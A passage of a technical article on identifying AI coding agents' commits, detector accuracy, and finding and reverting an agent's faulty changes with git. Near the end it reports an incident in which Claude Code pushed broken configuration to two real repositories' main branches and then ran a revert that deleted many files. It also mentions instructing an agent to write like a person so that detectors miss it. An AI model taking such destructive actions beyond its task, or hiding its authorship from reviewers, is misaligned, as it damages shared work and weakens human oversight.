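Over the same months, AIDev, which relies on pull requests, missed 79% of the repositories where Khosravani and Mockus found Claude Code commits, because Claude Code often commits without opening a pull request.

Configuration files also hint at unmarked work. Khosravani and Mockus found 21,078 projects with Claude configuration files in the April 2026 snapshot, and 63.6% of them also had at least one marked Claude commit. In Hora and Robbes' sample, 1,219 of 2,168 repositories with agent files (56%) had marked commits. The remaining projects may contain unmarked agent commits, or someone may have added the file but hardly used the agent.

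Other researchers also treat their counts as minimums. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) searches for commit markers and bot accounts, and notes that this method misses inline edits, untracked tools and squash merges. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) argues that undetected agent activity is much more common in newer projects. If so, the measured difference between old and new projects is smaller than the real one.

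Commits and pull requests that such a search doesn't flag can't be assumed to be human work either. Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, searched the 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels as human and found explicit signs of an AI tool in 334 (5.0%). That search depends on visible traces, so its count is also a minimum. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, point out that AIDev attributes pull requests to agents based on metadata, without confirming who wrote the code.

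A count of matches is a lower bound only if wrong matches are rare. In October 2025, a quarter of the checked message matches were unconfirmed, so some of the 850,157 commits may not belong in the count. The hand check pooled several tools, so it doesn't give an error rate for Claude Code. Still, searches miss agent work for such ordinary reasons that the true total is very probably higher.

### A repository where agents made every commit

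Measuring what share of agents' commits a search finds requires knowing every commit that agents made. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) identifies the lack of such ground truth as a major obstacle to detecting AI-written code. People rarely record which commits came from an agent except by marking them, and marked commits can't show how many agent commits are unmarked.

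The proof project whose agents inherited their developers' git credentials is an exception, because agents wrote all of its formal code and made all 2,778 of its commits. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* reports 464 commits under accounts named after agents, in addition to the 324 under people's accounts that credit an agent as co-author. Together, these 788 marked commits are 28.4% of the total. Searching by author alone would have found only the 464, or 16.7%.

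The result is useful because it measures recall, the share of an agent's commits that a search finds. The census of 180 million repositories couldn't measure recall because it could only compare one search with another. The proof project can't measure precision, the share of flagged commits that are an agent's, because its repository has no human commits for a search to flag by mistake.

One repository also can't give a general rate. The team used several tools, including Claude Code, Codex and its own system TeXRA, and set up agent accounts and trailers only after the early months. Depending on whether and when a team sets these up, it might mark anywhere from almost none of its agents' work to nearly all of it. The project was also unusual because the people on it set goals and reviewed results but wrote no code. The claim that agents made every commit comes from the team itself, and git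 can't confirm it.

The share of agent work that is marked is therefore unknown for most repositories, but the 28.4% figure shows that a search can miss most of an agent's commits even when nobody is trying to hide them.

### Detecting agents from style and content

When a commit has no mark, a detector can use only its message and its changes. Horikawa and colleagues tested this kind of detection on 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 GitHub repositories. About 170,000 of these had marks from one of five agents. More than four fifths of the marked commits came from Claude Code, and the rest came from Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Jules. The study left out Codex because its search rules couldn't identify Codex's commits.

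The remaining commits, labelled human, came from three periods, the earliest of them before AI coding assistants. For the main test, the researchers used only human commits from June 2025 onwards, when coding agents were already in use. They proceeded as follows:

1. They labelled commits as agent or human according to their marks.
2. They deleted attribution lines, tool links and vendors' templates, and replaced any remaining tool names with a placeholder.
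3. They trained detectors on some repositories and tested them on others, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by learning one team's habits.
4. They chose the score above which to flag a commit using separate data, and fixed it before the test.

Agents made 5.9% of the 2,704,768 commits in the test set. The best detector weighed the words in each commit's message and code changes, and reached an AUC of 0.859. This means that, given a randomly chosen agent commit and a randomly chosen human one, it would score the agent commit higher about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

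The detector had an AUC of 0.859, but at the threshold chosen for flagging commits, only 33.2% of flagged commits were by agents. It found 49.7% of the agents' commits.

The detector mostly picks up long messages. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. A version given only the message reached the same AUC as the full detector, 0.859, while one given only the code changes reached 0.716. A very simple detector using only the number of words in the message and the numbers of changed lines and files reached 0.789.

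When Horikawa and colleagues then compared commits of similar size from the same repository, programming language and month, the best detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.860 to 0.600. Without differences in size to use, the detector does only somewhat better than guessing.

Ana's fix, with its five-word message and twelve changed lines, would therefore probably look human. A colleague's large change, explained in several paragraphs, might look like an agent's. People also write longer messages than they did before AI assistants, which reduces the contrast.

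A newer language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, performed about as well as the word-based detector. Given 16 labelled examples, it scored 4,000 commits with an AUC of 0.802, compared with 0.799 for the detector on the same commits.

### Unfamiliar agents and changing habits

A team will also run its detector on work by agents that weren't in the training data. To simulate this, Horikawa and colleagues removed one agent at a time from training, along with every repository it appeared in. The word-based detector's AUC was then 0.524 for Claude Code, barely better than guessing, and 0.630 for Copilot. A detector built on 32 measurements, such as message length and the types of file changed, scored 0.702 for Claude Code and 0.706 for Copilot.

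Even that second detector found only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits at its chosen threshold, which suited the other agents but not Claude Code. Results for Cursor, Devin and Jules were much better, with AUCs of at least 0.893, but they are based on few commits, including only 75 from Devin.

Detection of familiar agents also varied over time. An unchanged detector trained on commits from June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. One possible explanation is a change in how often Copilot's commit messages included the line "Initial plan", which can remain after a squash merge. The share of Copilot messages with that line fell from 26.3% in February 2026 to 8.8% in April and later recovered.

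This makes it risky to estimate trends in agent use with a detector. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* reports that the amount of code detected as likely AI-generated is falling in active repositories. Developers may be using less AI-generated code, or the detectors may be recognising less of it. The second explanation seems more likely, given the sharp rise in marked commits elsewhere.

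### What the detector would do with 10,000 commits

Suppose a team runs the best detector on 10,000 commits with the same 5.9% agent share:

1. There are 590 agent commits and 9,410 human ones.
2. The detector finds 49.7% of the agents' commits, so it catches about 293 and misses about 297.
3. Those 293 are 33.2% of everything it flags, so it flags about 883 commits.
4. The other 590 or so flagged commits are human.

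The team would have twice as many false alarms as correct flags and would still miss half of the agent commits it was looking for. If it reverted every flagged commit, it would undo about 590 human commits.

The cause is the large number of human commits. The detector wrongly flags only 6.3% of them, but 6.3% of 9,410 is as many commits as the agents made in total. Precision depends on the agent share in this way:

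```
precision = (recall × share) / (recall × share + false-alarm rate × (1 − share))
```

If recall stays at 49.7% and the false-alarm rate at 6.3%, changing only the agent share gives these results for 10,000 commits:

| Agent share | Agent commits caught | Human commits wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 621 | 7% |
| 5.9% | 293 | 590 | 33% |
| 20% | 994 | 502 | 66% |
| 50% | 2,485 | 313 | 89% |

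The same detector's precision can be poor or excellent, depending on the share of commits that agents make. It will rise as that share grows, even if the detector doesn't improve. In a repository where agents already make half the commits, most of its flags would be right, though it would still miss half of the agents' commits.

A stricter threshold raises the share of flagged commits that are by agents, but it misses most agent commits. When Horikawa and colleagues took only the top 1% of scores from the detector with 32 measurements, 31.6% of those commits were by agents, compared with 18.4% at the detector's normal threshold. However, the top 1% contained only 5.3% of the agents' commits. Reading 100 commits to find about 32 by agents could be worthwhile for a team with no other evidence.

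The labels behind these figures are also uncertain. Some of the "human" commits that the detector flagged may be unmarked agent work, which would make its real precision higher than measured. But the researchers removed the marks from the test commits themselves. A developer who strips the trailer to hide the agent may well shorten the message too, which would make the commit harder to detect. Horikawa and colleagues say they don't know whether the figures are too high or too low overall, and plan to inspect high-scoring human commits by hand.

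### Higher scores on pull requests

Some published results look far better than this. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) tests how well a model can tell five known agents apart, using 33,580 pull requests from AIDev. It reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, of 97.2%. The data contained no human pull requests, so the model would have attributed one of Ana's own pull requests to an agent.

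The average is also high partly because Codex, which was easy to recognise, accounted for 65% of the pull requests. The model found only 57% of Claude Code's. Ghaleb suggests that maintainers could use the model to flag likely AI-generated pull requests and enforce their policies. The 97.2% figure doesn't support that use, because it doesn't measure how often the model would flag a person's pull request.

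*AgenTag*, Ghaleb's later paper, includes human pull requests and removes the agents' marks. Its detector separated agents from people with an F1 of 0.89. It still scored 0.81 when it used only the title and description and was tested on repositories outside the training data. That second test covered only the 810 repositories that had both agent and human pull requests.

Classifying pull requests is easier than classifying commits because the detector can use a pull request's title, description and often several commit messages together. The result applies to the whole pull request, so if Ana pushed a correction to an agent's branch, the detector couldn't separate her commit from the agent's.

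The test also used equal numbers of agent and human pull requests. If the detector with an F1 of 0.89 made as many mistakes on one group as on the other, it would find 89% of agents' pull requests and wrongly flag 11% of people's. At an agent share of 5.9%, about 34% of its flags would then be correct, close to the 33% for commits, though it would find far more of the agents' work.

Horikawa and colleagues observed the same effect with a detector that read only commit messages. On a balanced sample of 4,000 commits, it had an F1 of 0.780, averaged over agents and humans, which is about what Ghaleb's detector had scored using the commit messages from pull requests. When Horikawa and colleagues adjusted the result to the real agent share of 5.9%, their detector's precision was 16.9%.

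An average F1 can also mislead when the sample is unbalanced. The best commit detector averaged 0.919 on the full test set because human commits dominated the calculation. A detector that never flagged anything would label 94.1% of the commits in that set correctly but find none made by agents.

### Habits that survive without a trailer

Ghaleb's work is more useful for showing which agents have recognisable habits. *AgenTag* reports that 97% of Copilot's pull requests began with an "Initial plan" commit, and that Codex wrote very short titles, descriptions and messages. The earlier fingerprinting paper had described Codex's messages as detailed and multi-line. It measured how much message format helped to identify Codex, but not in which direction Codex differed from other agents. Trailers also made other agents' one-line messages count as multi-line. After removing the trailers and checking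 the direction, Ghaleb found that Codex wrote the least.

Removing all explicit marks hardly affected the identification of Codex or Copilot, but it lowered the F1 for Claude Code from 0.717 to 0.446. Claude Code commits under the developer's own account, so both the account and the writing style are weak evidence once the trailer is gone. The 0.446 may be too high, because AIDev could include a Claude Code pull request only if its developer had left the trailer in.

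Developers could also change an agent's habits on purpose. Ghaleb notes that a line in a file such as `CLAUDE.md` telling the agent to write plainly and like a person might be enough to lower a detector's accuracy. Because message length is such a strong signal for commits, asking for short messages would probably lower accuracy considerably by itself.

Horikawa and colleagues recommend that maintainers who need to know which commits came from an agent require disclosure and check for it automatically, for example with a build check for a trailer. Such a check can't detect which commits without a trailer should have had one. It would work better if every commit had to state whether an agent was involved, because a developer who wanted to hide the agent would then have to lie rather than just leave out the trailer.

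## Finding an agent's changes after a bad deployment

Suppose the checkout page of Ana's shop starts failing just after a release. The team needs to find the change that broke it, and can do so without knowing who made that change. But it may then need to find everything else the same agent or session changed, which depends on attribution.

### Finding the cause without knowing the author

The search for the cause starts with the deployment system, which should have recorded the commit behind each release. If the last good release has the tag `release-41` and the failing one `release-42`, this command lists every commit that is new in the failing release:

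```
git log --oneline release-41..release-42
```

If deployment records are missing, a tag can still provide the starting point for finding the agent's changes. jpaul.me recommends tagging a known-good state before giving an agent a large change.

The team can then use `git bisect`, which runs a binary search. Git checks out a commit about halfway between the good release and the bad one, the team tests it, and the result rules out roughly half of the remaining commits. For 200 commits this takes about eight tests, and doubling the number of commits adds only one more. A script can do the testing:

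```
git bisect start release-42 release-41 --
git bisect run ../check-discount.sh
git bisect reset
```

According to Git's manual, the script should exit with code 0 if the version works and 125 if the version can't be tested, for example because it doesn't build. Any other code from 1 to 127 means the version is bad. The manual advises keeping the script outside the repository. This is especially sensible with agents, because they often edit tests along with code, so a test inside the repository could change between commits.

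Bisection can still give a wrong or incomplete answer. If the script has to skip a commit right next to the culprit, git can't determine which of the two introduced the fault. The team should run the script on `release-41` before starting. If the old release now fails too, the cause may lie outside the code, where bisection won't find it.

How precisely bisection can locate the bad change depends on how the team merges pull requests. With merge commits, the `--first-parent` option makes git test only the main branch's own sequence of commits, so it finds the pull request that broke the page. If the 200 commits came from 50 pull requests, this takes about six tests. A second bisection inside that pull request then finds the exact commit. With squash merges, the search ends at one commit containing the whole pull request, which could be thousands of lines.

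When an error report identifies a line of code, running `git blame` on the failing release is a quick way to find the commit that last changed that line. But that commit may only have reformatted the line, or the line may be correct and have received a wrong value from somewhere else. The team should therefore test the version just before the commit before concluding that the commit caused the error.

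### Does a team need attribution to recover?

People sometimes say that a team must know which commits an agent made in order to recover from its mistakes. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. To recover, the team has to find the faulty change.
2. To find it, the team has to know which commits the agent made.
3. The agent's other commits may contain the same fault.
4. Only a record of authorship can lead the team to those commits.

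A team can restore service by rolling back the deployment before anyone knows what went wrong, but it still has to find the faulty change before it can safely release from the main branch again.

The claim that finding the fault requires knowing the agent's commits is simply false, since bisection works the same way whoever wrote the code.

Whether the fault is likely to recur depends on its cause. A mistyped variable name probably affects one place. If Ana's agent wrongly assumed that the shop stores prices before tax, it may have made the same mistake in every file it edited that morning. The cause could also be an instruction shared by several agents. Robbes and colleagues explain that agents add guidance files such as `CLAUDE.md` to the model's prompt, so one wrong sentence there could mislead every developer's agent. The team should then look for all agent work done since someone added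 the sentence, not just Ana's session. The file's history would normally show the date, but Robbes and colleagues estimate that 20% of projects with such files keep all of them out of git.

A team doesn't always need to know which commits came from agents to find every copy of a fault. If the fault has a recognisable form, such as a call to a particular rounding function, `git grep` will find every copy in the current code, whoever wrote it. A fault with no common text, such as a missing permission check, is harder to find because someone has to read the changes. If 60 of 200 commits came from agents, knowing which ones saves reading the other 140. A team could read all 200, but reading every commit soon becomes impractical with several repositories or a few months of work.

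The best objection to this argument is that a team can restore the last good release without knowing who or what wrote the code. The team redeploys `release-41`, bisects to find the faulty commit, reverts it and releases again. This is the right procedure for an isolated fault, and working out what wrote the code would only delay it.

The objection fails when the same fault may be present in other files or repositories, because bisection finds where one failure began, not others that haven't shown up yet. It also fails when the agent is still running, because the agent could push the same change again after the rollback or make it in another repository. To stop the agent, the team has to know which account, token or session it is using.

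So a team can usually restore service without attribution, but may need it to decide whether the incident is over.

### How many commits a trailer search would miss

Suppose the team decides that the fault may recur, so it searches the 200 commits for agents' trailers. Agents made 60 of the commits, but the team doesn't know that. If 28.4% of agents' commits are marked, as in the proof project described earlier, and all the marks are trailers, the search finds about 17 of the 60 and misses about 43.

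If an agent's commit broke the checkout page, the chance that it is among the 17 with trailers is only about 28%, assuming that faulty commits are as likely to have trailers as any others. Bisection would find it with or without a trailer. If ten of the 60 commits repeated the fault, the trailer search would return about three of them on average. A team that fixed only those three would leave the other seven unfixed.

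Other records can fill much of the gap. In this table, the counts after the first row are invented:

| Evidence added | New agent commits found | Human commits also returned | Agent commits found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailers | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Agent accounts and branch names | 9 | 0 | 26 |
| Push log | 10 | 2 | 36 |
| Session logs | 12 | 0 | 48 |
| Time window | 7 | 9 | 55 |
| Files touched | 2 | 6 | 57 |

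The team ends up with 74 commits to read, 57 of them by agents, and has still missed three. The order matters because the later kinds of evidence are weaker. A push from an agent's own account is fairly direct evidence, whereas a commit made while an agent was running could easily be a person's.

Searching by account finds commits that came through an agent's account but name a developer as author. Branch names can also help identify an agent's changes. In October 2025, Robbes and colleagues found about 2.1 million matches on GitHub for branches beginning with `codex/`, but only 305 for the address `codex@openai.com` in commits.

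A branch name can survive in the git history after someone deletes the branch. GitHub's *New options for controlling the default commit message* (2022) explains that the default message for a merge commit includes the name of the merged branch. This command looks for it:

```
git log release-41..release-42 --merges -E \
  --grep='from [^/ ]+/(codex|claude|copilot|cursor)/'
```

It finds pull requests, so the team still has to check whether a person added commits to them. It finds nothing if the team squash-merges.

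A list of merged pull requests doesn't fully show how code reached the main branch. According to GitHub's *Pull request merges*, a pull request is also marked as merged when its commits reach the branch another way, such as through another pull request or a direct push. The label appears even if the pull request never met the branch's protection rules.

**Push log.** An agent using Ana's credentials pushes under her account, but its pushes may still be identifiable in the log, for instance by the address of the server it runs on. If the log records the branch's position before and after a push, `git log <before>..<after>` lists the commits that the push added. Some may be Ana's own, which is why the table has two human commits in this row.

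**Session logs.** When an agent runs `git commit`, git prints the new commit's short ID, and the session log normally records that output. The team can therefore search its collected logs for the IDs of all 200 commits:

```
git log --abbrev=7 --format=%h release-41..release-42 |
  grep -rhoFf - session-logs | sort -u
```

A commit ID can also appear in the log because the agent read the project's history, so somebody has to check that the ID follows a commit command. If a person later rebased the commit, its ID will differ from the one in the log. `git patch-id` may still match the two commits, because it computes a value from the changes and ignores line numbers and whitespace.

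The session log is also the quickest way to get from the faulty commit to the rest of the agent's work. If the commit came from Copilot's cloud agent, searching every branch for the same `Agent-Logs-Url` link lists the session's other commits, as long as the trailers are still in their commit messages.

If the agent's log is gone but a developer remembers using the agent between 9:00 and 11:30, any commits she made in those hours may contain the agent's changes. Git's `--since` and `--until` options use the committer date, which changes when somebody amends or rebases a commit. The author date normally stays the same, so the team should print both with `%ad` and `%cd`. Either date could be false, so the time of the push is a useful check.

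**Files touched.** Finally, the team can list commits that changed the same files as the agent's known work:

```
git log release-41..release-42 -- src/discount.ts src/tax/
```

This is a reason to read a commit, but it isn't evidence that an agent wrote it. Reading it is still worthwhile because a repeated fault is probably more likely in related code, and the team needs to find that fault even if Ben wrote the commit.

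### What happens to each mark when someone rewrites a commit

An agent's commit may start with a trailer, a signature and a note, and reach the release without any of them. Operations such as amending and rebasing create new commits, and each handles the marks differently:

| Operation | Trailers | Author | Signature | Git notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amend | Kept unless someone edits the message | Kept by default | Lost; git may add a new one | Copied only if configured |
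| Rebase | Kept unless someone edits the message | Kept | Lost; git may add a new one | Copied only if configured |
| Cherry-pick, which copies a commit to another branch | Kept unless someone edits the message | Kept | Lost; git may add a new one | Not copied |
| Squash merge on GitHub | Depend on the new message | Usually the pull request's author | Lost; GitHub signs the new commit | Not copied |
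| Full history rewrite | Kept unless the rewrite changes messages | Kept unless the rewrite changes names | Removed by default | Not copied by git |

Rebasing can make signatures misleading. If Ana's git signs automatically and she rebases a branch containing an agent's commits, git replaces the agent's signatures with hers, and a search for the agent's key misses those commits. If the agent rebases Ana's branch, her commits get the agent's signature, and the same search returns them. Rebasing preserves the author field, so the team should compare each commit's author with its signing key.

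Notes are easily lost because Git doesn't copy them during an amend or a rebase by default. According to Git's manual, the setting that allows copying is on for each command, but another setting, `notes.rewriteRef`, must specify which notes to copy, and it has no default value. Tools such as Git AI avoid this problem by writing new notes themselves.

Squash merges are the hardest to predict, because the resulting commit message depends on the repository's settings and whoever merges can edit it. With GitHub's default setting, a pull request containing one commit keeps that commit's message, including any trailers. If there are several commits, the default message has the pull request's title and a list of the commits. A repository can also be set to use only the title, which drops the trailers.

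A squash merge can also change the author. A participant in *Attributing a commit to a different author*, a discussion among LLVM compiler developers, explains that GitHub takes a squash commit's author from the account that opened the pull request. In *Improved attribution when squashing commits* (2019), GitHub announced that it would credit each individual commit's author as a co-author. An agent that authored its commits should therefore still be credited when Ana's pull request is squash-merged. Claude Code's commits have Ana as the author by default, so Claude Code is credited only if the trailer is included in the squash commit's message.

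Even when the names survive, GitHub warns that squashing loses information about who authored the original commits and when they made their changes.

GitLab has had a similar problem. The user request *Include Co-authored-by lines from MR commits in squash commit message* explains that GitLab's squash template can credit the commits' authors but loses co-author lines in the commit messages. It gives Claude Code as a typical case.

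A squash merge also produces a new signature that proves little about the original work. Mergify's *(Un)signed commits* describes how GitHub turned several unsigned commits into one signed commit. A pull request whose original commits were unsigned can therefore pass a rule requiring signatures on the main branch. GitHub's "Rebase and merge" button replaces signed commits with unsigned ones.

Horikawa and colleagues recommend that agent makers record attribution in a form that survives edits and squash merges, and they suggest signed commit metadata. Signing would make changes to the record detectable, but a squash merge creates a new commit without the original metadata or signature. The suggestion would work only if GitHub and other hosting services copied the record into the new commit.

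### Full history rewrites

Rewriting the full history does the most damage to the evidence, but a team may have a reason to do it after an incident. For example, if an agent committed a password, the team may want to remove it from every old commit. The usual tool is `git-filter-repo`, which Git's manual recommends over the older `git filter-branch`.

The tool gives rewritten commits new IDs and removes their signatures and any non-standard fields. A normal full rewrite also clears the reflog and deletes the old objects from that copy. Names, dates and trailers stay the same unless the team changes them.

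By default, git-filter-repo updates old commit IDs quoted in commit messages. It can't update the IDs in session logs, Agent Trace records or the team's incident notes. The team can match these to the new history using the `commit-map` file, which lists old commit IDs alongside new ones. According to git-filter-repo's manual, the next run overwrites this file, so the team should keep a copy.

Newer versions of git can preserve some signatures. Couder's *fast-import*, a change to git's import command, added a mode that discards only the signatures a rewrite has made invalid. If the agent committed the password last week, commits made before then would keep their signatures. Git's export command still strips commit signatures by default, so the team has to change that setting too.

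The safest order is to replace the leaked password immediately, make a complete copy of the repository, and rewrite the history only after the investigation. The rewrite can wait because the leaked password no longer works once it has been replaced.

### Changes that git never sees

An agent with Ana's access can break the checkout page without committing anything. It might run an SQL command that changes prices in the live database, or change a server setting through a cloud provider's console or command-line tool. It could also switch on an unfinished feature, delete stored images or edit a file directly on the server. None of these changes would appear in `git log`, even if every commit had an accurate trailer.

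A failed rollback is often the first sign of a change outside the release. If the team restores `release-41` and the page still fails, something else has probably changed, although the agent may not be responsible. For example, an outside payment service could have failed at the same time. A migration, a script that changes a database's structure or contents, can also leave the page broken, because rolling back the release doesn't undo the migration's effects.

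The team then has to check the database's log, the cloud provider's audit log and the history of any settings service, if those records were turned on. Like the push log, they will show an agent using Ana's credentials as Ana. The session log can show whether the agent ran the command, and comparing its timestamps with those in the other logs can connect the command to its effects. If the command started a script, the team also needs the version of the script that ran.

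## Undoing an agent's changes without new damage

Once the team knows which commits to remove, it has to undo them without breaking the work that people have added since. `git revert` is usually the right tool because it leaves the history intact. But a revert can break the program, and in one case an agent's revert did far more damage than the original mistake.

### How git computes a revert

Git doesn't simply run a commit's edits backwards. A comment in Git's early source code describes the operation as a three-way merge, the method git also uses to combine two people's work. For a revert, git compares these versions of the project:

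- **Base:** the faulty commit.
- **Current:** the branch as it is now.
- **Parent:** the commit just before the faulty one.

It then goes through each part of each file:

1. If the current version still matches the faulty commit, git puts back the parent's version. This undoes the change.
2. If the faulty commit didn't alter that part, git keeps the current version. This protects later work.
3. If all three versions differ, git reports a conflict and leaves the decision to whoever is running the revert.

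If Ben has since edited one of the lines in Ana's fix, the revert will stop with a conflict at that line. Edits to neighbouring lines can also cause a conflict, as can reformatting that doesn't change what the code does. According to Git's manual, `git revert --abort` restores the state before the revert, and `git revert --continue` resumes the revert after someone has resolved the conflict.

A revert works on whole commits, so reverting Ana's fix also removes the two lines she wrote herself.

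### When a colleague has built on the agent's function

Suppose the agent had put the rounding into a new function, `roundToCent`, in `discount.ts`. Two days later Ben calls that function from `refund.ts`. The team then finds that the checkout page is charging the wrong amounts, and reverts the agent's commit:

| Version | `discount.ts` | `refund.ts` |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's commit (base) | Defines `roundToCent` | Doesn't call it |
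| Current branch | Defines `roundToCent` | Calls it |
| Parent commit | Doesn't define it | Doesn't call it |
| After the revert | Doesn't define it | Calls it |

Git handles each file correctly by its own rules and reports no conflict, but the refund code now calls a function that doesn't exist. The shop uses TypeScript, whose compiler would catch this if the team ran it. In a language without this check, the team might not notice the error until a customer's refund fails.

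Some breakages get past a compiler too. Suppose the invoice code used to add a cent to offset the old rounding error, and Ben deleted that correction after the agent fixed the error. Reverting the fix brings back the error but not the correction. The program still builds and runs, but some invoices are off by a cent.

A conflict is often the better outcome, because it makes somebody look at the code. To find the first kind of problem, the team can search for `roundToCent` with `git grep` before reverting. Finding the second kind requires a test that checks the invoice totals. If people still need the function, the team can run `git revert --no-commit`, put the function back, test the result and commit the changes together.

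A language model asked to adapt a revert to the current code can still introduce new faults. *Skill Issue* (2026) describes a system that created practice tasks for coding agents by having a model rewrite the reverts of old pull requests to fit a project's current code. A static check of 280 of these tasks rejected 56. In 36 of them the model had removed an import that the remaining code still needed, and in 26 it had deleted the only call to a function but kept the function (six had both faults). An earlier check had passed 36 of the 56. It required only that the revert make a test fail, and code that doesn't compile fails every test. Old pull requests are harder to revert than recent ones, so the failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary incidents, but a team could easily make the same mistake of treating a failing test as evidence that a revert worked.

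### Merge commits, squash merges and several commits at once

A merge commit has two parents, so git can't tell which one to go back to. It refuses the revert until someone chooses, as jpaul.me shows. For a bad pull request merged into the main branch, the answer is almost always the first parent:

```
git revert -m 1 <merge-commit>
```

Reverting the merge removes everything the pull request brought in, but it can cause problems if the branch is merged again. *How to revert a faulty merge* (Torvalds and Hamano, 2008) explains that the revert undoes the merge's changes to the files but leaves the merge in the history. Suppose Ana's branch had commits A and B, the team merged it and reverted the merge, and Ana then adds a correction, C, to the same branch. When the team merges the branch again, git treats A and B as already merged and their removal as a deliberate later change, so it brings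 in only C, which probably corrects code that is no longer there.

The remedy depends on how Ana or her agent repaired the branch:

- If they added C on top of A and B, the team should revert the revert first, and then merge.
- If they rebuilt the branch as new commits from the updated main branch, the team should just merge it. Reverting the revert would bring back the old version and make it collide with the new one.

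An agent told only to "fix the branch and merge it again" could repair it either way, so somebody needs to look at the branch before choosing a repair.

Torvalds recommends finding the faulty commit inside the branch and reverting or fixing only that where possible, rather than reverting the whole merge. Reverting a merge makes later bisection harder, because the revert is one large commit that undoes many small ones. If a fault first appears in the revert, git can't narrow it down further. Torvalds accepts that sometimes a branch wasn't ready and the whole merge has to be reverted.

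Squash merges make this simpler. The pull request is a single ordinary commit on the main branch, so `git revert` needs no `-m`. Git also has no record that the main branch contains A and B, so merging the repaired branch later brings in A, B and C together, provided nobody has merged the main branch into the repaired branch first. But the team can't use git to revert only A, because A isn't a separate commit on the main branch.

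When a team reverts several commits, the order matters. Suppose an agent lowered the shop's free-delivery threshold from €50 to €40 in one commit and from €40 to €30 in the next. If the team reverts the older commit first, git compares a base of €40, a current value of €30 and a parent value of €50, and reports a conflict. If the team reverts the newer commit first, the threshold returns to €40, and reverting the older commit then restores €50 without a conflict.

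The team should therefore list the newest commit first. Git once sorted the commits by date whatever order the user gave, which hid mistakes, but it now follows the command line. These commands prepare three reverts as one change (the IDs are invented) and show which files it affects:

```
git revert --no-commit 7c1a9e4 3fd20b8 b7e41d0
git diff --cached --stat
```

Combining the reverts into one commit keeps the main branch from passing through a half-reverted state, but separate revert commits would be easier to reinstate one at a time. In either case, the message should list the original commit IDs and give the reason for the revert. Git's automatic message includes the ID but not the reason, which Git's manual strongly recommends adding.

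### Revert, reset, rollback or forward fix

The team can also use a forward fix, a new commit that corrects the fault and keeps the rest of the change. This would probably be best in Ben's case, because it corrects the checkout page without removing `roundToCent`, which the refund code uses.

| Method | What it restores | What it leaves alone | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert | The files' earlier content, apart from later work | Data and the running release | Later code may depend on the reverted change |
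| Reset and force-push | The branch's earlier position | Everyone else's copies of the repository | It can drop colleagues' commits, and a stale copy can push the bad ones back |
| Deployment rollback | The earlier running program | The main branch and the database | The old program may not work with a changed database |
| Forward fix | Correct behaviour, if the fix is right | Damage already done to data | It takes longer and can add another fault |

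Rolling back the deployment first gives the team time to choose between a revert and a forward fix. But if the new release renamed a database column that the old release still reads, a forward fix may be the only quick option. A reset makes sense for commits that nobody else has yet. On a shared branch, the usual reason to reset is to remove something that should not remain in the history, though old copies of the repository will still contain it.

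### Revert and fix rates for agents' pull requests

Two studies give some evidence of how often projects use reverts and forward fixes on agents' work. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed merged pull requests for 90 days. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later pull requests that fixed a fault in the original within 30 days, using hand checks for a sample and a language model for the rest. Both studies use AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests, and cover merges from roughly the first half of 2025.

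| Author | Reverted within 90 days | Fixed within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| People | 11.5% | 2.3% |

In the first column, only Codex and Devin differ from people by more than chance could easily explain. The figure for people in the second column covers a slightly shorter period, in which agents' merges had a rate of 3.7%. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents and people within the same repositories and found that the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. That estimate has a wide range of uncertainty, from 1.10 to 2.39, and the Claude Code figure is based on only 63 pull requests.

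Codex has the lowest revert rate and the highest fix rate, possibly because its mistakes were small enough to correct without removing the whole change. But the studies chose their repositories differently and measured different things, so the contrast may not mean much.

Kraishan counts a pull request as reverted if a later commit to its most-changed file has a message that looks like a revert. That commit could be undoing someone else's change to the same file, especially if the file changes often. The method also misses bad code that people rewrite without mentioning a revert. The 11.5% figure for human pull requests probably overstates how often people's own changes get reverted.

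Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Code Doesn't Stick*, report a much lower number: 2.66% of 33,580 agent pull requests contained a reverting commit, from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot. This number measures a different rate because it counts reverts among a pull request's own commits, which will include steps that agents and reviewers undid before the merge.

A study of 500 reverting commits attributed about 22% to unintended side effects or overengineering, another 22% to code that didn't work correctly, 18% to code quality and 12% to dependency problems. When an agent has changed more than it needed to, a partial fix is a good option because some of the change may be worth keeping.

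Agents also make many of the repairs. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, the same agent opened 69.6% of the pull requests that fixed an agent's merge, and people opened 27.4%. Neither their study nor Kraishan's measured how often repairs caused damage, so the evidence on that comes from individual incidents.

### A revert that deleted 151 and 723 files

In August 2026, a developer wrote on the site of the software company Karakun about an incident with Claude Code, running Opus 5. The developer had asked for a script to tidy up a build configuration file in YAML, a text format for settings. The script had a bug and produced invalid YAML.

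Claude tried to test the script, but the test imported it, and importing the script ran it. The script then cloned two real repositories, committed the broken configuration to them and pushed it to both main branches.

Claude noticed when the build failed, and tried to undo the commits. It was working in a shallow clone, a copy that omits older history to save time and space. This one contained only the latest commit. Claude ran:

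```
git revert --no-commit HEAD
git commit
git push origin main
```

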